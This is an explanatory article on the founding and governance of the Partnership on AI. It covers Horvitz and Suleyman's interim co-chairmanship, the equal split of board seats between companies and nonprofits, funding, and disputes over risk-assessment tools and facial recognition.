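# Eric Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman as founding co-chairs of the Partnership on AI, 2016

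## What was the Partnership on AI, and why did Horvitz and Suleyman lead it at the start?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in which companies, universities and civil society groups, such as human rights and consumer organisations, discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and recommend ways of building and using it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI in New York on 28 September 2016, together with DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google owned. Its full name was the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind led it as interim co-chairs for the first months, when it had no staff and only half of its board.

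According to the press release reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the partnership aimed to advance public understanding of AI and to formulate best practices, meaning recommended methods that no member has to follow. Members would research subjects such as fairness, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, and publish the results under an open licence. The launch website of the Partnership on AI (2016) added the aim of providing a regular platform where AI researchers and other people with a stake in the technology could talk to each other. The founders also promised to set up working groups for sectors such as healthcare and transport, and to fund third-party studies.

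According to the release, PAI "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This still left PAI room to shape policy in other ways. Statt reported in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that Horvitz told reporters the founders had no objection to working with public agencies. As PAI's first executive director, Lyons (2018) repeated the no-lobbying point to Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, and in the same passage offered PAI as a resource to policymakers, for example through research on AI policy.

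Sources disagree on whether PAI had five founders or six, partly because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and the two can be counted as one company or two. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted five founders, each with one seat on a planned board of ten, and noted that Google would fill its seat from DeepMind. PAI's website also referred to five founding companies but carried biographies of six people, because Google had a representative besides Suleyman. During the negotiations, on 1 September 2016, the New York Times reported that DeepMind had asked to take part separately and that the question was still unresolved, in an article that survives as Stanford University's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. The founders seem to have compromised by naming DeepMind in the announcement but having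 it share a board seat with Google.

Partnership on AI's *About Us*, a later page, counts DeepMind and Google as one company and adds Apple, which joined in January 2017 and received founding status. This also gives six founding companies: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft.

### How competitors came to found it

AI was in the news in 2016 for both its successes and its problems. In March, a DeepMind program beat a champion at the board game Go. WRVO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a National Public Radio report on the launch, described three problems. A Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter soon turned offensive. Tesla's autopilot failed to detect a white lorry against a bright sky, and the driver died. Google's advertising algorithms faced accusations of racism and sexism. Subbarao Kambhampati,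 president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, told the reporter that some companies had already been forced to create their own best practices.

Horvitz had studied public attitudes to AI himself, analysing thirty years of New York Times articles on the subject with Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* quotes their finding that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and had stayed more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in recent years. At the launch, Statt reported, Horvitz named an "echo chamber of anxiety" as one thing that had pushed him and his colleagues to act. That phrase is more alarming than his own findings, which showed growing worries about particular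 issues but mostly optimistic coverage.

Fear of regulation was probably another motive, though the founders left it out of their announcement. The New York Times article, in Stanford University's copy, reported that the industry was worried that regulators would write rules for its AI work, and that it planned a "self-policing organization" in response. No one named in the article admits to this motive. By the launch, the plan for self-policing was gone, and the co-chairs told reporters that PAI was in no way a regulatory body.

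The idea for the partnership came from researchers. According to the launch website, several scientists at the companies began informal talks about a joint nonprofit early in 2016, after years of conversation at workshops and conferences. Hager and Horvitz (2016), in *World’s Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, likewise traced it to "early discussions among colleagues". Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that a group of research leaders, not the companies' communications departments, had created PAI. She said these leaders had in certain ways "grown up together in the academic research field".

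The biographies on the launch website largely support what she said. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's representative, had spent about eleven years at Microsoft and then worked at Facebook. Greg Corrado of Google had come from IBM Research. Francesca Rossi of IBM had sat on the executive council of the AAAI, where Horvitz had once been president. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, was also a professor at New York University. Suleyman was the exception, as he had left university without a degree and had come to AI through business and public policy.

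The companies were not easy to bring together, even though the people involved already knew one another. In an interview with VentureBeat, Lyons was asked whether people might come to see PAI as toothless. She attributed its slow start to the need for the "six fiercest competitors in the sector" to agree on a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the parties intend to do together, before they could found the organisation and invite others in. Lyons was not present for this, as she joined as PAI's first employee a year after the launch, but reporting from the time fits her account. At the start of September 2016, a memorandum was going round the five companies, with a tentative plan to announce the still unnamed group in the middle of the month. It is not clear whether this was the document Lyons meant. The launch website does not include it, so it is hard to know what the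 competitors had promised one another.

The founders modelled the partnership on the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work together on freedom of expression and privacy, according to an unnamed person briefed by the organisers and cited in the New York Times. Outside groups were therefore part of the plan before the launch, and the founders promised them half the seats on the board in the press release.

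### The two co-chairs and what they wanted

Horvitz held a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford and directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. He had experience getting AI researchers to discuss the effects of their work. Around 2009, as president of the AAAI, he organised a study in which researchers assessed how likely superintelligent machines were. He later funded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project intended to report on AI's effects on society every five years.

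Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and was its head of applied AI, responsible for applying its technology to practical problems. In February 2016 he launched DeepMind Health, which built technology for Britain's National Health Service. His earlier career had little to do with computing. At 19 he dropped out of Oxford to help set up a telephone counselling service. He then worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, the mayor of London, and later helped start Reos Partners, a consultancy that helps groups with different interests work together on complex problems.

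None of the launch documents explains why the founders chose Horvitz and Suleyman. Their biographies suggest that the founders may have valued Horvitz's standing among scientists and Suleyman's ability to run negotiations between organisations that want different things. The two also came from rival companies, so neither Microsoft nor Google held the chair alone.

Horvitz told Xconomy that PAI would be a "fiercely independent" nonprofit, with people from policy, law and science to balance the companies on its board. He saw competition as part of the problem, since a company with slightly better algorithms gets more attention, which drives the whole industry to work faster, and research on the social effects had not kept up. As an example of possible joint work, he told reporters that the companies had discussed releasing training data openly so that everyone could more easily build systems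 without hidden biases, according to Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft created a partnership*. Years later, in MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, he recalled that the founders had wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process" in their conversations. The foundation has funded PAI since 2017, so he was speaking to a sympathetic publisher.

Suleyman (2016) put openness first in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*. He described a forum that would break down barriers between the AI teams of leading companies and help people in other fields understand and assess the teams' work. He also called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability".

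What Suleyman and Horvitz described to reporters on the same day was weaker than accountability. PAI's eight founding tenets included opposition to AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, but Quartz reported that both men said PAI would not impose sanctions on a company that broke the tenets. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said in Statt's account. He said the companies would learn from one another and be open about where they were struggling. Guruduth Banavar of IBM conceded to WRVO's reporter that PAI could not stop rogue uses of AI either. The only pressure on a company was therefore publicity and the opinion of other members. Companies in such arrangements can be accused of ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding rules.

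The co-chairs also wrote a joint letter to prospective partners, PAI's term for its member organisations, whether or not they have a seat on the board. In *Partnership on AI*, Horvitz and Suleyman hoped for "a place for open critique and reflection" and wrote that the partners would decide what PAI did. They signed as "Founding Co-Chairs", though their title at the launch had been more modest.

### What "interim co-chair" meant

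The launch website lists Horvitz and Suleyman each as "Interim Co-Chair" but does not describe the role. According to the site, the board would guide PAI and commission its conferences, projects and working groups, and an executive director would oversee daily operations. In September 2016 the companies had named their representatives, but the board still had no nonprofit directors, who were to come from universities, foundations, civil society and other not-for-profit bodies. PAI had no executive director until it appointed Lyons in October 2017.

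The co-chairs' visible work was to take questions from the press, give interviews and invite technology companies, research groups and nonprofits to join. The public record does not define their powers, including whether they could spend money, admit partners or overrule the other company representatives.

Although they were PAI's spokesmen, the co-chairs did not always speak for it. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 30 November 2016, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) listed Horvitz first as PAI's interim co-chair and second as head of a Microsoft laboratory. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) mentioned the co-chairmanship but told the senators that he was speaking in his role at Microsoft. He recommended public money for research, easier access to government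 datasets and, perhaps, formal industry standards on ethics that "do not impede innovation". Such advice would have fit poorly with PAI's statement on lobbying if it had come from PAI.

The companies also pledged to fund PAI for several years with an undisclosed sum, Xconomy reported. In the autumn of 2016, company employees chaired PAI and held every filled seat, and their employers were its only announced funders. The independence Horvitz spoke of depended on a board that did not yet exist.

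OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory backed by Elon Musk, and Apple were both missing from the launch, though both had begun discussions with the founders, according to Statt. When a reporter asked about Apple's absence, Horvitz replied that the company was enthusiastic and that he would "personally hope to see them join", as SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) reported. He may have been understating how close Apple already was. When Apple joined four months later, PAI said the company had been collaborating with it since before the first announcement, in a statement that MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprinted. That would explain why Lyons remembered six competitors involved in the memorandum when the newspapers had counted five.

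## How did PAI get a board with equal numbers from companies and nonprofits?

When the founders announced PAI, only company representatives had board seats. In the launch release, the founders promised "equal representation of corporate and non-corporate members on the board" and said the founding companies would share leadership with "independent third-parties" such as academics, user group advocates and industry domain experts. An industry expert might well work for a company, so it was not yet clear who would count as non-corporate.

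Parloff reported a board of ten, so the founders needed five people from outside their companies. They said they were talking with the AAAI and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research group. Of the two, only the AAAI had someone on the first full board.

### The board of January 2017

On 27 January 2017, PAI announced that Apple had joined as a founding member. This raised the company seats to six, and PAI named six nonprofit directors to match. In the statement that MacDailyNews reprinted, PAI called the new body its Board of Trustees and said all twelve members would have equal voting rights.

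| Company directors | Nonprofit directors |
|---|---|
| Greg Corrado, Google/DeepMind | Dario Amodei, OpenAI |
| Tom Gruber, Apple | Jason Furman, Peterson Institute for International Economics |
| Ralf Herbrich, Amazon | Subbarao Kambhampati, AAAI and Arizona State University |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | Deirdre Mulligan, University of California, Berkeley |
| Yann LeCun, Facebook | Carol Rose, American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) |
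| Francesca Rossi, IBM | Eric Sears, MacArthur Foundation |

Gruber was the only newcomer among the company directors. He had co-founded the company that made the voice assistant Siri and had worked on Siri's future direction at Apple since 2010, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). He said joining would benefit Apple, its customers and the industry, and that he wanted to discuss how to advance AI while protecting privacy. *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (Vanian, 2017) adds that all the companies could benefit from working together against negative public attitudes to AI.

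The six nonprofit directors had little in common except that none worked for a business. Two were university professors, one of whom also represented the AAAI. Furman was an economist at a think tank. Sears came from a foundation that began funding PAI that year, and Amodei came from a laboratory that was itself building AI. Only Rose came from a group that campaigns for people's rights, although PAI soon admitted many such groups as partners.

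PAI divided the work among three levels. The board would set the direction and oversee activities in general. An executive steering committee would guide, commission and evaluate particular activities within the limits the board set. An executive director appointed by the board would run the organisation day to day. PAI promised "balanced representation" at the leadership, executive and operations levels, but it gave an exact ratio only for the board. It scheduled the board's first meeting for 3 February 2017 in San Francisco.

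### Partners and a director

In May 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 22 new partners: eight companies, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony, and fourteen nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Allen Institute. By then PAI called its board the Board of Directors. At a two-day retreat in Chicago, the directors had agreed to set up working groups on best practices and a fellowship for people at civil society groups. They also planned a prize for research papers on AI and society, and a series of "grand challenges" to encourage work on long-term social problems. They were still looking for an executive director.

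In October 2017, the Partnership on AI named Terah Lyons as its director. She had been a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation and, before that, an adviser to the United States chief technology officer at the White House. There she helped run an initiative on the future of AI that consulted companies, researchers and civil society, much as PAI wanted to do. Her first tasks included creating a steering committee of advisers from different sectors. This was probably the committee PAI had described in January, so the board seems to have had no committee or director under it for most of 2017.

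PAI admitted another 21 partners on the same day, only four of them companies, which by its own figures brought the total to 53. Companies made up about a third of the partners but still held half the board seats, because the founders had promised equality between companies and nonprofits, not representation in proportion to membership. The board also controlled who could become a partner, since it has to approve every application, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*.

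### What became of the co-chairs

Suleyman was not on the board in January 2017. Parloff had reported that Google's representative would come from DeepMind, but the seat the two companies shared went to Corrado, who worked for Google. Corrado had been among PAI's leaders since the launch, when *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) listed him alongside the two co-chairs. According to PAI's governance page, the shared seat rotates yearly, so Suleyman may have been left off the board only because Google took the first turn.

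The January statement did not mention a chair or co-chairs, and it is unclear when the co-chairmanship ended. In their welcome letter to prospective partners, which a blogger had posted by April 2017, Horvitz and Suleyman described "balanced governance by diverse stakeholders" as part of PAI's design and signed as "Founding Co-Chairs". "Founding" could mean that they had already stepped down, but the word can also describe founders who are still in office. PAI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from 2021, still links to the letter from "our Founding Co-Chairs".

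Horvitz became sole chair between the end of November 2016, when he was still using the title of interim co-chair, and 2018, most likely in 2017. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which summarises PAI's tax returns, lists him as the only chair for 2017, with Sears as vice chair and Suleyman as an ordinary director. However, the 2017 list includes two directors who joined in 2018, so PAI may have given the titles people held when it filed the return. PAI later called Horvitz its "Founding Board Chair" and Sears its "Founding Vice Chair", which suggests that the new board chose them early on.

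PAI may not have been a legal entity while the two men led it. Its 2021 page dates its formal establishment to late 2016, but Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, gives 2017 as the year of formation.

ProPublica lists Suleyman as a director for 2017 and 2018, and Thore Graepel, also of DeepMind, for 2019 and 2020. People from DeepMind therefore seem to have held the shared seat for about three years running. If the seat rotated every year, it did not alternate between DeepMind and the rest of Google.

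Horvitz was still chair when Lyons resigned, effective 31 January 2021. *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* announced that Rebecca Finlay, a board member from a Canadian research institute, would become acting executive director. That October, Horvitz told partners in *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO* that the board had unanimously given her the job permanently.

The Partnership on AI (2023) announced that Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, succeeded Horvitz as chair on 4 October 2023. Horvitz became chair emeritus and kept an ordinary seat until 2024, when he and Sears left the board. Natasha Crampton, who heads responsible AI at Microsoft, joined at the same time, according to the Partnership on AI.

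After Holland's term ended in March 2026, the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, as chair. Every earlier chair PAI has named, including both interim co-chairs, worked for a founding company. The companies therefore supplied the chair for more than nine years while holding about half the board seats.

Both founding co-chairs now work for Microsoft, and neither is on PAI's board. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Google in 2019 as a vice president for AI products and policy, and left in 2022 for the venture capital firm Greylock. He then co-founded the consumer AI company Inflection AI and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman*. Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer when he joined the board of an education charity in February 2026, according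 to BriefGlance's *AI Pioneer Joins K-12 Board to Champion Human Decision Skills* (2026).

### Has PAI kept to equal numbers?

The Partnership on AI's bylaws now require what its founders promised, that as many sitting directors come from nonprofits as from companies, according to its governance page. PAI also described the board as equal in *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, when Holland replaced Gruber and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook replaced LeCun. PAI explained there that each founding company's director serves a limited term on the company's behalf. When one leaves, the company can send a colleague.

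Nonprofit seats seem to have been harder to keep filled. ProPublica's list for 2018, the year Holland joined, has six directors from the founding companies and only three from nonprofits: Furman, Rose and Sears. Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan had left, and nobody from their organisations had replaced them. The list may be incomplete, as the 2019 list omits Rose, who appears in those for 2018 and 2020. If the 2018 list is accurate, company directors outnumbered nonprofit directors two to one at about the time PAI was describing the board as equal.

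Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* page from 2021 lists thirteen directors. The numbers were even again, with six from companies and six from nonprofits, if Corrado and Graepel count as one seat and Finlay, by then PAI's acting executive director, counts as a nonprofit director.

The equal split depended on counting OpenAI as a nonprofit. OpenAI was legally a nonprofit in 2017, and PAI listed it as one, so Amodei could take a nonprofit seat. But it was also an AI laboratory competing with Google and Facebook for researchers and results. If PAI had grouped it with the other AI developers, the first board would have had seven directors from the developers' side and five from the nonprofit side.

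OpenAI had no director on PAI's board for several years after Amodei left. Brittany Smith, OpenAI's head of UK policy and partnerships, joined the board in October 2023. OpenAI's structure has since changed. In September 2026 the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation described Bret Taylor as chair of both the foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

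PAI does not publish whether Smith holds a company or nonprofit seat, but the board's membership in 2024, when PAI enlarged it, offers a weak clue. In its tax return for that year, PAI reported nineteen voting members but named only eighteen people with board titles. By employer, those eighteen split evenly if OpenAI counts as a company and the BBC as a nonprofit. If both count as nonprofits, the split is eight from companies and ten from nonprofits. The split would also be even if PAI counted the BBC as a company and OpenAI as a nonprofit. That seems less natural for a public broadcaster, although the headline announcing Aythora's appointment listed the BBC separately from "the Nonprofit Sector". OpenAI's for-profit arm and the even split both suggest that OpenAI now holds a company seat, but the count is inconclusive because the nineteenth member is unidentified.

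Partnership on AI's *Our Team* listed seventeen directors in November 2026. Where it gave no employer, the table uses the one in PAI's announcements. The last column is an estimate based on each director's organisation.

| Director | Organisation | Likely side |
|---|---|---|
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Company |
| Sara Duffer | Amazon | Company |
| Jerremy Holland | Apple | Company |
| Helen King | Google DeepMind | Company |
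| Rob Sherman | Meta, formerly Facebook | Company |
| Premkumar Natarajan | Capital One, a bank | Company |
| Lama Nachman | None given; Intel when she joined | Company, if her seat is unchanged |
| Brittany Smith | OpenAI | Probably company |
| Jatin Aythora | BBC | Probably nonprofit |
| Christina Colclough | The Why Not Lab, which works on workers' rights and technology | Probably nonprofit |
| Esha Bhandari | ACLU | Nonprofit |
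| Angela Kane | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation | Nonprofit |
| Vukosi Marivate | University of Pretoria | Nonprofit |
| Lori McGlinchey | Ford Foundation | Nonprofit |
| Martin Tisné | AI Collaborative | Nonprofit |
| Nicol Turner Lee | AI Equity Lab | Nonprofit |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Brown University | Nonprofit |

This makes eight from companies and nine from nonprofits. If OpenAI counts as a nonprofit, the split is seven to ten. Reclassifying people cannot make the sides equal, because seventeen is an odd number.

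The most likely explanation is that IBM's seat is empty. IBM is the only founding company without a director on the roster. In August 2025 the Partnership on AI announced that Roslyn Docktor, an IBM vice president, was joining the board as Rossi left it. But the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* welcomes the other two directors from that announcement, Colclough and King, and does not mention Docktor, although it still lists IBM as a partner. A director from IBM would make the numbers nine and nine. Until one joins, the board does not meet the rule as PAI words it, because the rule applies only to sitting directors.

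## Did equal seats stop the companies from dominating?

Equal seats did not give nonprofits equal power over PAI. They held half the board's votes, which gave them a say in strategy and membership, but the companies provided more of the money in the years for which PAI has published figures. PAI took no position on facial recognition, which some of its companies sold and some of its nonprofits wanted to ban. The companies did not control everything PAI published, though. Its first research report was more critical of AI than one of PAI's best-known critics suggests.

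When PAI admitted its first large group of partners in May 2017, Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) raised the question of how much influence the nonprofits would have when PAI's advice could hurt the companies' business.

### Who pays for PAI

The founding companies first supported PAI with multi-year grants, according to its governance page. Other member companies make a charitable contribution every year. PAI treats its main corporate income as general operating support, so a company cannot reserve the money for a particular project. This makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable report, but a company can still give less, or leave, if it dislikes what PAI publishes.

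Companies provided 80% of Partnership on AI's income in 2024, philanthropy 14% and other sources 6%, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). For 2025 the split was 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic, according to *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures may be wrong, because PAI gave the same three percentages for its spending that year and may have copied one chart into the other. Its tax return partly supports the income figures, since rent, investments and other income besides donations made up about 7% of its $9.0 million revenue in 2024, close to the 6% in the annual report. The corporate share before 2024 is unclear because ProPublica's summaries of the tax returns do not separate companies from foundations.

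PAI depends on large donors. It received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, according to its tax return for 2024. About $15.0 million of that was money donors gave beyond roughly the first $700,000 each over the five years. The donors who gave more than that amount probably include the founding companies, but also the MacArthur Foundation, which made grants of $800,000 in 2020 and $750,000 in 2022.

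The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists grants totalling about $3.3 million, nearly all of it for general operations. The foundation had earlier put its support since 2017 at $2.6 million, and it gave a further $750,000 in 2025. Its grants up to 2024 equalled only about 4% of PAI's total revenue in that period. For most of that time, one of the nonprofit directors, Eric Sears, worked for the foundation. PAI received more foundation money in May 2026, when Humanity AI, a fund that pools philanthropic donations, gave it $500,000 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

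PAI's early surplus gave it some protection from its donors. By ProPublica's figures, it took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 but spent only $3.8 million, and it ended 2018 with net assets of $13.9 million, enough for nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate. PAI then spent more than it received in each of the next five years. By the end of 2023, its net assets covered about ten months of spending, so a founding company's departure would have hurt it much more than at the end of 2018.

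### What a seat on the board could do

Directors approve PAI's strategy and its overall research plans, but under its rules they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. According to PAI's governance page, this keeps directors from dictating results, even when a recommendation goes against the founding companies' profits. The rule also limits the nonprofit directors, so a director from the ACLU could not use her vote to toughen a report she thought too weak.

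The staff and the partners who join a project therefore have more influence over what PAI publishes. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2023* (2024) counted 19 partners from industry, 26 from universities and 74 from civil society. It listed OpenAI under civil society, which makes it less certain that OpenAI's director holds a company seat. Lyons told Congress in 2018 that each working group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit. She also said that partners would contribute to PAI's decisions but "never individually dictate" them. This does not rule out control by several companies that want the same thing.

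Large numbers help less if small organisations cannot afford to take part. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that PAI could not expect under-resourced nonprofits to turn up without pay and other support, and that providing this was part of levelling the playing field. A year earlier she had told Congress that PAI was still developing a programme to provide this support. She did not tell VentureBeat how much PAI paid or to whom.

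The interviewer also asked Lyons about ethics washing. She accepted that people could see an organisation like PAI as a "fig leaf for industry" and replied that its work would show otherwise. She argued that large-scale change requires the most powerful institutions to sit at the table with the least powerful. Whenever PAI brought groups together, it included civil society, academic and other voices alongside the companies, and she said that companies "can't veto our work" on the grounds that it might make them look bad.

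If she was right, a company could not block a critical report. It could still have influenced which subjects PAI took up and how far its recommendations went, and critics inside PAI complained about both.

### The dispute over California's bail bill

California's Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) was meant to end cash bail, the money that defendants pay to stay out of jail before trial, and expand the use of risk assessment tools. These are statistical models that use information such as a defendant's criminal history to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Courts use these predictions to help decide whom to release.

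Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a PAI partner, described PAI's work on the bill in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, December 2019). In November 2018, PAI's staff asked academic partners to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council of California, which the bill required to address bias in the tools. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame accepted that this might not legally count as lobbying, but thought PAI was trying to influence legislation despite saying it did not lobby.

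Ochigame and three colleagues at the lab objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, partly because records of arrests and convictions are a poor guide to how individuals behave. One colleague wrote that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. Another said that the presence of groups such as the ACLU and MIT made PAI's work look legitimate, and added, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

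The ACLU's Carol Rose had a vote on the board, so the colleague's complaint was literally wrong. But the complaint was about a draft, and Rose's vote gave the ACLU no control over drafts.

The group urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave PAI and give the money to organisations doing more substantial work on criminal justice. Ito agreed with some of the criticism. In a message to the hedge fund manager David Siegel, he complained that PAI "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that did not seem to work well. He kept the lab in PAI anyway, and PAI's 2025 list of partners still included the lab.

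In January 2019, Ochigame and the others joined a meeting between Ito and Suleyman. According to Ochigame, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort and said their original intentions had been nobler. In a message arranging the meeting, Ito had written that Suleyman wanted PAI to be "much more substantive" when he was setting it up.

This is a participant's account of a private conversation. Neither Suleyman nor Ito responded to The Intercept's request for comment. Ochigame stopped working for Ito in August 2019, immediately after Ito apologised for his ties to the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and wrote the article as a critic. The quoted emails are good evidence that people at the lab objected to PAI's draft. The evidence for Suleyman's opinion of PAI is weaker, because Ochigame does not quote a full sentence from him and describes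 a discussion of AI ethics in general.

PAI published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019. It set out ten requirements for the tools, most of which were unmet. The requirements included that governments open the tools and their data to outside researchers, give defendants the information they need to challenge a score, and publish regular independent audits. PAI opposed detaining anyone based on a score alone without an individual hearing. It also advised lawmakers to compare the tools, where possible, with other reforms as well as with the existing system.

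PAI offered two options in the report. Courts could stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until someone showed that the problems had been overcome, or governments could try to improve the tools. PAI gave policymakers a similar choice in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019). VentureBeat's 2019 article overstated the report by describing it as a call to suspend the tools.

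Ochigame does not mention the option of avoiding the tools. The article's quotation from the final version of PAI's statement matches the press release almost exactly, and includes a line that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession". But in the same release, PAI said that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted considered current tools unready for decisions to incarcerate people. PAI's published position was therefore stronger than the Intercept article suggested, though it fell short of the outright rejection the Media Lab group wanted.

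Both critics and supporters of the tools welcomed parts of the report. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit partner that had criticised the tools in comments to California, said it showed how far governments were from being ready to use them responsibly. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation and a leading supporter of pretrial risk assessment, agreed with PAI's principles in *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), but continued to recommend "validated, evidence-based" tools. This gives some support to the worry that PAI would make the tools look legitimate, but it does not show that companies had weakened the text.

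Outsiders cannot tell from the report who shaped it. Between 30 and 40 partners helped write or edit it, and a PAI researcher declined to name them when VentureBeat asked. Peter Eckersley, who helped bring the contributors together at PAI, later wrote on his website that they agreed on the requirements but not on whether such tools would ever be appropriate. His account suggests that the need for agreement, rather than corporate control, may explain the report's content. A group that publishes what its members can agree on will find it easier to list conditions for a technology than to call for a ban, however it divides its board seats.

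Ochigame also argued that PAI was free to criticise bail algorithms because none of its major companies sold them. This argument is harder to answer. PAI criticised PATTERN, a risk assessment tool for federal prisoners, even more firmly in 2020, but that was a government tool too. Facial recognition was a harder test because Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were all in that market.

### Why Access Now left

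Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a partner. It made two complaints in its resignation letter.

Access Now wrote in its letter that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI. It had joined in the hope of influencing companies, but had not found that PAI changed their attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. The letter gives no examples, so these claims are hard to check. They are still useful evidence because Access Now had spent a year as a partner, and because they concern what companies did after the discussions, which board seats cannot guarantee.

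The other was a disagreement over policy. Access Now wanted governments to ban technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It rejected approaches based on ethics or on managing risk, and concluded that it could not reconcile PAI's publications with its position. Any organisation that included both Access Now and companies selling facial recognition would have struggled to agree on a ban, so this disagreement does not show that the companies dominated PAI.

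Lyons replied for PAI in an interview with VentureBeat (2020), saying that changing industry practice took a long time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making "incremental choices" because of their involvement, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a competition to detect deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Taking part in a competition is weak evidence that a company has changed how it builds or sells its products. Lyons also said that PAI's work on fairness had influenced companies, but declined to name them.

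On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have most effect and was not always in the best position to take a stance. PAI had published a guide to the technology for policymakers and the public. Its partners included the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers. Both companies paused sales to American police in June 2020, during large protests, but Lyons did not claim that PAI had persuaded them.

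Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had also done no research on how AI helps large technology companies concentrate power, although it had started a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely. The week before, a congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. The lack of research on this subject and PAI's silence on facial recognition are the best evidence that the companies' interests limited its agenda. This evidence is indirect, because nothing shows that a company asked PAI to avoid either subject.

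Other campaigning groups have left since, though the ACLU stayed. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were all once partners, but none is on PAI's list for 2025. The list doesn't include their reasons, and they may have left for lack of time or money.

### What PAI says it has changed

For its tenth anniversary in 2026, PAI published a timeline of its achievements, *Progress Through Partnership*. Some of them concern the conduct of its member companies. According to PAI, Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on hiring the workers who label and check training data in 2022. PAI's report for 2023 adds that OpenAI committed to the same guidelines while developing GPT-4. These are the most relevant examples because paying and treating such workers better costs AI companies money. They also show that PAI took up subjects in which its members had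 a commercial interest. But both accounts come from PAI, and neither shows how the workers' conditions changed.

PAI's framework for synthetic media (images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered) went further than most of its guidance by requiring organisations that signed up to provide a case study of how they applied it. Sixteen did so in 2024, including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the human rights group WITNESS. The requirement put more pressure on companies than the founding tenets had, though PAI relied on each organisation to describe its own conduct.

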